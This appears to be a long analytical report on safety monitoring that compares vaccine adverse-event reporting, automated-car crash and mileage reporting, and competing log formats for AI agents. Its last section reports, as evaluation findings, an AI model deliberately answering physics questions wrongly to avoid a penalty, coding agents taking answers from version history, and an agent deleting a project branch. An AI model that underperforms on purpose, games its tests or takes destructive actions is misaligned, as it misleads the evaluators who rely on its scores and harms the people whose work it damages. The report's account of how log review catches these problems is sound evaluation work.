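On 16 December 2021 the committee voted 15 to 0 to recommend the mRNA vaccines over Janssen's. Both the new figures on clotting and the change in supply influenced the decision. In April the vaccines were scarce, and the models compared a Janssen dose with no dose. By December almost anyone could get an mRNA vaccine instead, which prevented more hospital admissions and whose rare side effects were less serious. Janssen's vaccine remained an option for people who could not take the others, and the committee still judged it better than no vaccine.

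### Counting doses and agreeing what a case is

VAERS analysts usually know only how many doses manufacturers distributed, and some of those are never given. For COVID-19 vaccines, providers reported the doses they gave, and CDC could break the figures down by age and sex. Fifteen cases in 7.98 million doses is an average of 1.9 per million, but the rate among women aged 30 to 39 was 11.8 per million, about six times the average. Calculating that rate required knowing how many women of that age had received the vaccine. CDC did not know the race or ethnicity of 39% of Janssen recipients, however, so it could not calculate reliable rates for racial and ethnic groups.

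Reviewers also needed a common definition of a case. By 21 April, VAERS had processed 13,725 reports about the Janssen vaccine, most of them about headaches, fever and chills. After doctors checked for clots and a platelet count below 150,000 per microlitre, 17 met the definition of TTS. The definition was new because doctors had not described the syndrome before that spring. A list of conditions drawn up in 2020 could not have named it, but VAERS accepts a description of any illness, so reviewers could sort the reports afterwards.

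Without a case definition and a dose count, the same database can badly mislead readers. The introduction to the case report *Severe Thrombocytopenia Two Weeks Following Immunization with the Janssen Ad26.CoV2.S Vaccine* describes all 13,725 reports as cases of clots with low platelets, about 800 times the real number. During a measles outbreak in 2015, an internet article used VAERS reports to claim that the measles vaccine had killed more than 100 Americans in a decade. Shimabukuro and colleagues write that many of those children already had serious illnesses or had died of unrelated causes, such as accidents.

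### What the systems missed

Reporting to VAERS is very uneven. A 1995 study found that it captured 68% of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine but under 1% of rashes after the measles vaccine. Deaths can be under-reported too. Among the million or so care-home residents who had a COVID-19 vaccine in the first month, Gee and colleagues expected about 7,000 to die from causes unrelated to it. VAERS received 78 reports of deaths among them, although the emergency authorisations required providers to report all deaths after vaccination. The low number seems to show mainly that about 99% of deaths went unreported, though Gee and colleagues present it as reassuring. Their better evidence is that the medical records and death certificates they could obtain pointed to ordinary causes. These documents can be slow to arrive. When Shay and colleagues reviewed 88 reported deaths after the Janssen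 vaccine, they had death certificates for 12.

Only VAERS covered enough people to find TTS, as the more careful systems were too small. By the time of the pause, about 3% of American adults had received the Janssen vaccine. If the Datalink's 10.2 million members were typical, about 300,000 of them had received it, and researchers could expect to see roughly one case. They could also expect about one case among the 338,765 recipients who had answered v-safe surveys. V-safe's daily questions also stopped a week after the dose, and at least half of the TTS patients first felt ill on the eighth day or later.

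The monitoring was still slow to show the size of the problem. Of the 54 patients eventually identified, 39 had received the vaccine before the pause, but the committee knew of only 15 cases when it voted to resume. The reported rate among people vaccinated before the pause later proved to be about two and a half times the rate the committee had seen. All 15 cases known at the vote were in women, but 17 of the 54 identified by the end of August were in men. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since patients took about a week to fall ill, and doctors then had to diagnose them and send in a report.

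Finding the problem helped later patients less than officials had hoped. On 13 April, CDC had warned doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, a common blood thinner. Five of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause died, as did three of the 15 vaccinated afterwards. These numbers are too small to show that treatment got worse, but there is no sign that it improved. Oliver and colleagues think the worst brain clots progressed too quickly for treatment to help.

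Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, took longer to appear. In May 2021, five months after vaccination began, VAERS produced the first American alerts about myocarditis after mRNA vaccination, according to the National Academies' *Vaccine Risk Monitoring and Evaluation* (2025). This time the Datalink was large enough to measure the risk. HealthPartners' *New study of 6.2 million patients shows mRNA COVID-19 vaccines are safe* reports 6.3 extra cases per million doses in the first week after vaccination among people aged 12 to 39.

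A review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged CDC's monitoring during the pandemic robust, timely and effective. But Inside Health Policy's *NASEM report CDC vaccine monitoring worked well during pandemic* (2025) notes that public trust in vaccines still fell, partly because the monitoring office explained its work badly. Pausing the Janssen vaccine in response to a safety signal also made people less willing to take it. In polling cited by MacNeil and colleagues, the share who were willing fell from 49% before the pause to 19% six days into it. Polls gave conflicting results on whether the pause had put people off other vaccines.

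### What an AI developer would lack

To monitor wrong payments the way CDC monitored clots, the company with the refund agent would first have to decide what to count as the equivalent of a vaccine dose. A Janssen recipient had one injection on a known date, but an agent has conversations, tool calls and refunds, and each gives a different rate. A hundred wrong payments in a million conversations is one in 10,000, but if only 20,000 of those conversations involved a refund, the rate among them is one in 200. Makers of automated cars can use miles driven. The company would also need a background rate, which is how often its human staff used to pay the wrong person.

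The Janssen vaccine was the same product in August as in March, so CDC could add up cases over six months. But companies change an AI agent's instructions, tools and sometimes its underlying model while customers are using it. Wrong payments over six months might come from five versions of the agent, and the combined rate would not describe any one version.

Vaccine officials could also draw on about three decades of safety monitoring by people outside the companies that made the vaccines. Any doctor or patient can report to VAERS, and health plans hold the records that the Datalink uses. The 2009 flu pandemic produced 10,000 reports about a single vaccine, which led CDC and FDA to improve electronic reporting. By contrast, an AI agent's developer and its business customers usually hold the logs, and an outsider who notices a pattern of failures may have no way to find out how often the agent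 was used.

FDA also had power over the vaccine that no agency has over most AI systems. The April pause was formally a recommendation, but the manufacturer could sell the vaccine only under an authorisation that FDA could change or withdraw. California's SB 53, by contrast, does not require developers to get an agency's authorisation before releasing a frontier model. Pausing the vaccine was also easier because Americans could still get two others. A company that had handed all its refunds to one AI agent would have to find staff to do the work before it could switch the agent off.

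## Crash and mileage reporting for automated cars

CDC could calculate how often clots followed the Janssen vaccine because providers reported the doses they gave. For automated cars, the natural equivalent of doses is miles driven, which any company that runs a fleet knows. Yet the US government has collected crash reports from these companies since 2021 without asking for their mileage.

### Disengagements and crashes

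California's legislature permitted testing of automated cars on public roads in 2012, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its first rules in 2014. Companies had to report any test crash that caused injury or damage. They also had to file an annual disengagement report, which gave the miles their cars had driven in automated mode and listed each time a safety driver took over because the technology had failed or something else seemed unsafe.

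These reports covered only testing on California's public roads. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) counts more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Companies carrying paying passengers did so under a deployment permit, which required neither disengagement reports nor crash reports. The state's reporting requirements therefore ended when real use began, although companies still sent the DMV their crash reports. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

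The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, used to receive crash notices that were limited and inconsistent across companies. On 29 June 2021 it served 108 companies with a Standing General Order, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Companies had to report any crash, including minor contacts, if the automated system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. They had 24 hours to report serious crashes, such as those involving a death, a hospital visit or an airbag deployment. The order also covers driver-assistance systems that need an attentive human, with lighter reporting requirements.

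NHTSA has amended the order three times. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) made no substantive changes. The second amendment, from May 2023, made some changes the industry had wanted and codified existing practice, according to Ballard Spahr (2023). The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) reduced the reporting requirements from 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, and they must report a minor one only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if their car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

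The order still doesn't require companies to report their fleet size or mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the published counts are therefore not adjusted for either.

### Forty crashes against ten

Suppose fleet A reports 40 crashes in a year and fleet B reports 10. If A drove 20 million miles, it had 2 crashes per million miles. B's rate is lower if it drove more than 5 million miles and higher if it drove fewer, so the crash counts alone don't show which fleet has the lower crash rate.

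Now suppose B discloses that it drove 8 million miles. Its rate is 1.25 per million, and it looks safer than A. But A works mostly downtown and B mostly in the suburbs:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| All roads | 40 crashes in 20 million miles (2.0 per million) | 10 in 8 million (1.25) |
| Downtown | 39 in 18 million (2.2) | 3 in 1 million (3.0) |
| Suburbs | 1 in 2 million (0.5) | 7 in 7 million (1.0) |

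Fleet A has the lower crash rate on both kinds of road. Fleet B's overall rate looked better only because seven-eighths of its miles were on the easier kind. Comparing the fleets requires knowing how many miles each drove on each kind of road.

### Three more ways to go wrong

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people make such errors whenever they treat data collected for monitoring or compliance as if it had been collected to compare systems. Besides missing mileage, the paper describes mismatches in the outcome, the driving conditions and who captures the data.

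Disengagement counts may not reflect how safe a company's cars are. A company that tells its safety drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, though it may well be more careful. The DMV says its reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

Crashes are closer to what people mean by safety, but companies had to report contacts that a human driver would never mention to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced 1,692 federal records from 2021–2024 to 977 separate incidents. They then removed about a quarter, including cases in which a person was driving or no crash had really occurred. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of the remaining 736.

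Comparisons between automated cars and human drivers can mislead if they mix crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would seem to crash about 75% more often.

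Driving conditions also vary by city. Waymo's *Safety Impact* estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on the mix of streets its cars use in Phoenix, and 6.71 in San Francisco.

The last mismatch is in how companies record and report crashes. NHTSA says a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Companies also fill in the same form differently. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, owned by General Motors, entered a remote operator. A researcher who took "none" to mean driverless would count 455 crashes for Waymo between 2021 and 2024 and one for all other companies combined.

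Tows can also make automated cars' crashes look more serious than they were, because companies often tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even after slight damage. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. If every crash with a tow counts as serious, reversing crashes seem to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

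### Waymo's figures

Waymo could compare its crash rate with that of human drivers because it had its own mileage data. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study of the crashes the company had reported to NHTSA over 7.14 million miles with no human driver. They compared these with human crash rates, adjusting for vehicle type, road type and unreported human crashes, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo's rate was 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury and 55% lower for police-reported crashes.

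The 7.14 million miles were too few to show much about the worst crashes. Waymo now estimates that human drivers have 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles. That is about 1.5 crashes over the same distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had more than a one-in-five chance of avoiding them entirely.

The company's latest analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, in five urban areas:

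| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The bottom row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Deaths alone are still too rare to judge, because human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles at the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data.

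Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that NHTSA estimates people never report. Without this adjustment, the 82% in the first row would be about 74%. The company also weights the benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most, which is sensible but can have a very large effect. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, made no adjustment for unreported crashes, and got a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of the 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's cars still have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers, by 76% on one benchmark and 90% on the other.

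Teoh and colleagues provide the best outside check. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on only two crashes. Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" against the automated cars.

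Injury figures make the cars' driving look somewhat safer than it is. Of those 64 Waymo cars, 31 had nobody inside. Using data from all companies, Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in injuries between crashes of driverless and human-driven cars. Fewer injuries are still a benefit, but some of that benefit would disappear if every car carried a passenger.

### Whose mileage?

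The law requires companies to report crashes, but Waymo chose to publish the mileage used in these comparisons. Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's figures too. A rough calculation suggests that misreported mileage can't explain their result. For 64 crashes to match the human rate, Waymo's cars would need to have driven only about 16 million miles, less than a third of the published total. Waymo also lets anyone download its mileage by location and the list of crash reports it counted.

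The bigger problem is that some companies don't publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars but could not calculate a crash rate. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), without mileage it is impossible to know how often other companies' cars crash. Companies with bad records have the least reason to volunteer their mileage, so the published rates are likely to come from the safer fleets.

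The federal data could not show whether Waymo or Cruise crashed more often per mile, but outsiders could partly compare them in San Francisco because the companies filed some mileage with another state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used those filings and found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise crashed considerably more often. However, Cruise had driven only about 750,000 driverless miles by then, and the companies may have operated on different streets at different hours.

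It also matters who controls other evidence, such as crash video. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never regained the right to run cars without a driver.

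Lin and colleagues write that the people with the fullest data usually have the most at stake in the result. They don't want to exclude companies, because often nobody else could do the analysis. Instead, they recommend open methods, outside audits and replication. The IIHS study is a replication of sorts, though not a completely independent one, since Teoh and Kidd helped write a checklist for such studies with members of Waymo's team.

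Researchers can do limited analysis without mileage data. Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, and so could include every company. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path made up a far smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. This comparison does not show which group crashes more often.

### The evaluation contract

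Lin and colleagues propose that anyone planning to compare deployed systems should first write an "evaluation contract", a statement of the claim they want to make and the evidence it would need. They want developers and regulators to consider this before deployment, because information about use and failures may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. The table applies their headings to NHTSA's order as it stood in 2021.

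| What the contract specifies | For automated cars | In the 2021 order? |
|---|---|---|
| The ability, and an outcome that represents it | Safe driving, measured by injury crashes on the scale police use | Partly: crashes, but on a different injury scale |
| Exposure | Miles driven, by month | No |
| Conditions of use | Miles by city and type of road, with and without a driver | No |
| How people record events | One threshold, with standard codes for damage and crash type | Partly: one form, but much of the detail in free text |
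| Who can see and check the data | Public files that outsiders can reanalyse | Partly: public, with redactions |

Lin and colleagues describe the proposal as conceptual, and nobody has tested whether writing such a contract leads to better data. But the history of these reports allows a rough test of the proposal's premise that people could have specified the evidence in advance.

NHTSA could have known most of what is in the table. By 2021, California had required testing companies to report mileage for seven years, and traffic researchers routinely measure crashes per mile. NHTSA's databases already had standard codes for injuries and crash types. Its authority to order "any person" to answer specific questions looks broad enough to cover mileage, although a company might have disputed that. But the agency wrote the order to find defects, and a description of each crash helps more with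 that than a fleet's mileage does.

Nobody had listed stalled cars as a problem. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority described a series of emergency calls about automated cars that had stopped in traffic, some for hours. Neither reporting system required reports of these stops because they were not crashes, and the DMV learned of them from the news and social media. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. A contract written in 2014 would probably have required reports of mileage but not of stalled cars.

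### Could anyone rebuild the missing data?

Some missing mileage data is easy to recover later. Waymo published its mileage for 2020 to 2024 after the fact, and researchers could then calculate rates for those years. The company had kept the records, but outsiders had lacked access to them. This is a much better position than federal agencies were in after the SolarWinds breach, when some had kept no logs. State filings preserve part of the mileage for Cruise, which General Motors has closed. Recovering more depends on what General Motors kept and is willing to release.

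Details missing from the crash reports are harder to recover. Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each company's descriptions of its crashes and classify each crash by type. Its classifications matched the form's other fields 74% of the time. But the descriptions omitted some facts, including the airbag in 20 of 112 crashes in which one opened. The companies' wording also influenced the model. The damage showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in 7 of them.

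Outsiders probably cannot rebuild the record of stalled cars. San Francisco officials thought the calls they knew of reflected only a fraction of the stops, because many happened late at night when few people were around to notice. The companies may have logs of these stops.

Collecting reports of nearly every crash also made more work for researchers. Teoh and colleagues discarded as too minor 78% of the crashes they reviewed, and they call this kind of hand-coding unsustainable as fleets grow. The low threshold did let them choose their own cut-off later. NHTSA's higher 2025 threshold will save researchers work, but they will have no reports of minor crashes in which another driver hit the automated car, and any trend that spans the June 2025 change needs careful interpretation.

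### New rules in California, and a slower federal effort

California's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, about twenty months after its first draft. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says some take effect at once and others over the following months. The main changes to reporting are:

- Companies must report their mileage in both testing and deployment.
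- They must report crashes whatever permit they hold, in the federal format, and must go on doing so if NHTSA drops its order.
- Disengagement reports end. Companies instead report system failures, hard braking during tests, and "immobilizations", when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it.

An immobilization report must include how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time. The DMV could write those questions only because it had seen such incidents. The Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis still apply, according to Inside Global Tech (2026).

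The rules also require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, and another 50,000 without one, before a company can deploy an ordinary car. Human drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so they would average 0.2 crashes over 50,000 miles. This much testing can expose a badly flawed car but can't show that a car is safer than a human driver. That evidence has to come from use after deployment.

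Federal policy has changed less. Early in 2025 there was speculation that NHTSA would repeal its crash-reporting order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, but the agency eased it instead. In June 2026 it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated cars, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A month later it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first federal performance standards for these vehicles, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). The same month, the transportation secretary asked Congress for "national data-sharing initiatives".

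Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles counted separately. The missing mileage data will matter more as other fleets grow. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA has cleared Zoox, a robotaxi company that doesn't publish its mileage, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Zoox still needs permission from each state, and California's new rules will require it to report its miles. Unless NHTSA renews it, the federal order will expire in April 2028, more than a year before the consortium is due to finish.

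## Competing log formats for AI agents and evaluations

Companies that log AI agents have no shared format, whereas Waymo and Cruise at least used the same federal crash form, though they filled it in differently. At least four schemes for naming the parts of an agent's trace were in use in 2026. The most widely backed, from the open-source project OpenTelemetry, had old and new versions that did not match.

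### One payment under two naming schemes

A trace is made up of steps called spans. For the refund agent, the outermost span covers the whole task. The spans inside it cover each call to the language model or to a tool, such as the identity checker or the payment service. Every span records its own identifier, the identifiers of the trace and of the span that contains it, and its start and end times. Software can use these to put the steps back in order even if they ran on different machines.

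Each span also has named fields that describe what happened, and these fields differ between schemes. The table shows a payment and the model call before it, first with OpenTelemetry's names and then with those of OpenInference, a scheme from Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI. The names come from OpenTelemetry's list of fields, *Gen AI*, and from a comparison called *Four schemas, ~90% the same problem*. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

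| What the field records | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference |
|---|---|---|
| Type of step (payment) | `gen_ai.operation.name` = `execute_tool` | `openinference.span.kind` = `TOOL` |
| Which tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` = `pay_refund` | `tool.name` = `pay_refund` |
| Type of step (model call) | `gen_ai.operation.name` = `chat` | `openinference.span.kind` = `LLM` |
| Which model | `gen_ai.request.model` | `llm.model_name` |
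| Tokens read | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | `llm.token_count.prompt` |

Suppose the company has a second refund agent, which another team built with OpenInference's tools. One day the first agent makes 300 payments, 3 of them to the wrong person, and the second makes 200, with 10 mistakes. An analyst who searches for spans in which `gen_ai.tool.name` is `pay_refund` will find only the first agent's 300 payments and 3 mistakes, an error rate of 1%. The true rate is 13 in 500, or 2.6%. The search runs normally and 1% is believable, so the analyst has no reason to look further.

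If the company ran only the second agent, the same search would find nothing. Zach Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns in a May 2026 slide deck, *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, that mismatched names "produce zeros in dashboards with no errors" (Groves, 2026). OpenTelemetry (2026) notes in a November blog post that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

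### What OpenTelemetry standardises

OpenTelemetry provides formats and tools for collecting records from ordinary software, and many companies had adopted it before AI agents became common. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) reports that the project reached the foundation's highest level of maturity in May, with over 12,000 contributors from more than 2,800 companies. Its work on generative AI is much newer, and the project set up a group for it in April 2024, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*.

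The group writes "semantic conventions", which are lists of agreed names and their meanings. They cover model calls, agents, tools, document searches, token counts, response times, evaluation results and calls made through the Model Context Protocol. OpenTelemetry has a separate protocol for moving records between systems, which the rival schemes' products also accept. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that two teams can therefore exchange valid records and still disagree about what a model call means.

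The conventions also require little. For a span that records a call to an agent, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* always requires only two fields, the operation type and the model provider. Tools must add the agent's identifier and version, and the conversation's identifier, only when they have them. Tools leave out instructions and messages unless the user opts in, because these often contain personal data.

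In the case of the wrong refund, a trace could follow the conventions exactly and show that the identity checker ran before the payment service, without showing that the identity check failed. The failed match would be in the tool's result field, which Greptime says tools should record only where privacy policies permit. The trace might not show an error either, because the checker worked properly. Companies can keep the full content in separate storage with its own access rules and put only a reference to it in the span, which Greptime reports the conventions recommend for large volumes or sensitive data. An investigator would then still have the evidence, but only if the company had set up the storage before the refund went wrong.

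### Names that came before the standard

In a history of the conventions, Groves explains why there are several schemes. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, companies soon needed to monitor software built on models like it. During 2023 and early 2024, OpenInference, OpenLLMetry and Langtrace each invented their own names because no common ones existed. OpenTelemetry's first versions of the conventions, in mid-2024, covered little for tools, agents or evaluations, and by early 2025 none of the large independent projects had fully adopted them.

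Groves thinks the conventions became good enough for real use only with version 1.37, in mid-2025. Earlier versions had tools record each message in a conversation as a separate event, which made long conversations hard to search, so version 1.37 replaced these events with three fields for the instructions, inputs and outputs. It also renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`.

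The new name is clearer, since one company's model is often available through another company's service, but the change broke every search that used the old name. Some values also changed, such as the code for the company xAI, which went from `xai` to `x_ai`. An engineer who replaced only the field's name in every query would still miss xAI's records.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells tools that already used version 1.36 or earlier to keep sending that version by default, so that people's dashboards don't break. Users who want the new version have to turn on the `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` setting, and the tool should then stop sending the old one.

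The rule protects companies that already have working dashboards, but it also applies to companies that have none. A team that installs one of these tools for the first time gets the old names unless it knows about the setting, so new users keep producing data in the old format. When ARPA changed its network protocol in 1983, it cut off contractors who did not switch, but OpenTelemetry has no network to disconnect anyone from.

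### What the tools send

Groves looked at what individual products emitted in May 2026. This table gives the main results.

| Software | What it sent |
|---|---|
| Langfuse and OpenInference | Their own names, with adapters that strip out OpenTelemetry's |
| Vercel AI SDK | Mostly its own names, with some of OpenTelemetry's |
| Spring AI | The right names, but with every value stored as text, including token counts |
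| OpenLIT | Close to the new version, but with some wrong provider codes, and tool calls merged into the step above |
| OpenLLMetry | A partly finished move to OpenTelemetry's names, with old names sent alongside |
| LiteLLM | The new version on request, with both the old and new provider fields |
| OpenTelemetry's own Python tools | The new version on request, and otherwise a format based on version 1.28 |
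| Pydantic AI, AWS Strands and Microsoft Agent Framework | The new version, with few faults |

The survey is the judgement of one engineer, Groves, who jokingly calls it a "Personal Totally Objective Tier List". Groves also worked closely with the Strands team, which did well in it, and Datadog was among the first commercial products to support version 1.37. But anyone can easily check many of the faults by reading the raw records, as Groves recommends. Groves's summary of the talk describes teams that believed they were sending the new version but were sending older or non-standard data.

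The tools that follow the new version most closely tend to be agent frameworks that produce their own traces. Many of the others are add-ons that people wrote because early frameworks did not produce traces. A company building logging into a new framework can use the current names from the start, but a project with users from 2023 also has to support those users.

### Still in development

OpenTelemetry labels its generative AI conventions "Development", meaning that names and structures can still change. In version 1.42.0 it moved them from its main collection to a separate repository. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) explained in June that the group could then revise them without waiting for the project's other releases.

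Wang checked the new repository on 21 August 2026 and found that it still had the Development label and no official release. In October, Villela and Nissen (2026), who work for two monitoring companies, described the field as "fragmented right now" in the summary of a conference talk. Arize's documentation, last changed on 8 October, also treats the conventions as unfinished. Its *Semantic Conventions* says OpenInference has stronger stability guarantees and covers more tools, but Arize expects the two schemes to converge as OpenTelemetry's settles. Arize has an interest in recommending its own scheme, but its claim about stability seems to be right.

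The formats show signs of converging. In May 2026 Arize proposed giving OpenTelemetry its code for recording the activity of popular AI frameworks, which people download millions of times a month. The offer excluded OpenInference's names, and Datadog noted that OpenTelemetry's conventions would remain the official vocabulary. If OpenTelemetry accepts, many developers could move to its names by updating a package. The rival projects would then share most of their code and differ mainly in how their products display the results.

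### How a field name becomes hard to change

Suppose the refund company has a dashboard that adds up spending by provider and an alert that sounds when too many of one provider's calls fail. Both use `gen_ai.system`. An engineer updates the logging tool and turns on the new names. The dashboard then shows zero spending, which someone will probably notice. The alert also counts zero failures, so it stays silent, just as it would if no calls were failing.

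The engineer can correct both in an afternoon if there are only two, but a large company may have hundreds, written by people who have left. Its stored records are a problem for longer, because a search covering the past year has to look under both names until the old records expire. If the company keeps records for twelve months, the last of them expire a year after its last tool switches.

Engineers have three main ways to soften the change:

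- A tool can send both names for a while, as LiteLLM does for the provider field. Dashboards keep working, but the records take up more space and nobody has a strong reason to finish the move.
- Software between the agent and the database can translate the records. In May 2026 OpenTelemetry gained a component that converts names from OpenInference and OpenLLMetry into its own, so a company can change formats without touching the agent's code.
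- The monitoring product can translate records as they arrive. Arize's product adds OpenInference names to records that use OpenTelemetry's and keeps the originals. If a span already has both names and the values disagree, the OpenInference value takes priority.

Translating everything into one scheme also avoids the pairwise links described earlier. But when OpenLIT merges a tool call into the step above it, the call has no span of its own, so no later conversion can recover exactly when it started and ended.

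Old names may also spread through AI-written code. Groves warns that language models tend to write what is most common in existing code, and most existing code uses the names from before version 1.37. The more code uses the old names, the more often coding assistants will write them. A developer can avoid this by giving the assistant the current documentation.

Groves, Datadog, Greptime and Arize all discuss moving between log formats, but none of them estimates the hours or money a migration takes. The closest evidence is how long the work has taken. OpenLLMetry began renaming its fields in early 2026, and by May it had finished the parts for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Gemini but not the rest. OpenTelemetry wrote in November that, for each framework, engineers have to find where they can attach the logging, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result,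 and maintain it whenever the framework changes.

So the cost of rework, w in the earlier model, is unknown for log formats. An estimate would be useful because w strongly affects whether early adoption is worthwhile. Automatic translation suggests that w is low when only the names differ, but it is probably higher when the structure differs too. For example, OpenTelemetry stores a conversation as one structured block, while OpenInference gives every message its own numbered fields.

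The history also suggests that an early standard was likely to be wrong. Within about a year, a company that adopted OpenTelemetry's conventions in 2024 had to change its searches or stay on an old version. A company that chose OpenInference had more stable names but may now have to translate them. Either company could keep its traces from 2024, while one that waited for a finished standard would have none from that year.

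### Logs from evaluations

Developers also keep logs when they test agents, and the tools for these logs have developed largely separately. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is an open-source framework for running evaluations. Three newer tools help people search and study the resulting logs: Docent (from the research group Transluce), Inspect Scout (Meridian Labs) and Revealer (the safety organisation Apollo Research).

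Kirgis and colleagues, who used Docent to find the faulty airline tasks, argue in their May 2026 paper that nobody can trust an agent's benchmark score without its log. They collected examples of three kinds of problem from hundreds of logs they read and from other evaluators' reports.

A score can overstate or understate an agent's ability. Some coding agents found the answer in the project's version history, while a scoring bug in one set of tasks understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability by 16%. In one test, OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because it might be penalised for doing too well. Even an accurate score may not show whether the agent's work is useful. The software's maintainers would not have accepted half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark. Scores can also hide harm, since a coding agent that fails by deleting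 a whole branch of the project gets the same zero as one that fails through a typing mistake.

In the airline study, for example, the researchers looked for tasks that nearly all 13 agents failed and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively more often. They used these patterns to write a rubric for judging logs. Two language models then read each task's instructions, log, final answer and official answer, without being told the result, and decided whether the agent deserved to pass. The researchers checked each question by hand.

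Removing the faulty tasks nearly doubled the average chance of passing five times in a row. Some increase was almost inevitable because the search began with tasks that agents failed. Judging from the two averages, agents had only about a 1.6% chance of passing the removed tasks five times in a row. The result depends on whether those tasks really were faulty. Cuadron and colleagues provide some outside support that they were, having already reported many of the same faults, which the researchers learned after finishing their work.

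One objection to log analysis is that it relies on a language model to judge the log, and someone then has to check that model's judgments. It can also be expensive if the logs run to a million tokens each. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding one behaviour in a finished log is easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that a judge needs to read each log only a few times. They want evaluators to test the judge against human labels on logs that weren't used to write the rubric. Their claim that log analysis costs less than running more tests is plausible, but they argue for it without comparing actual costs.

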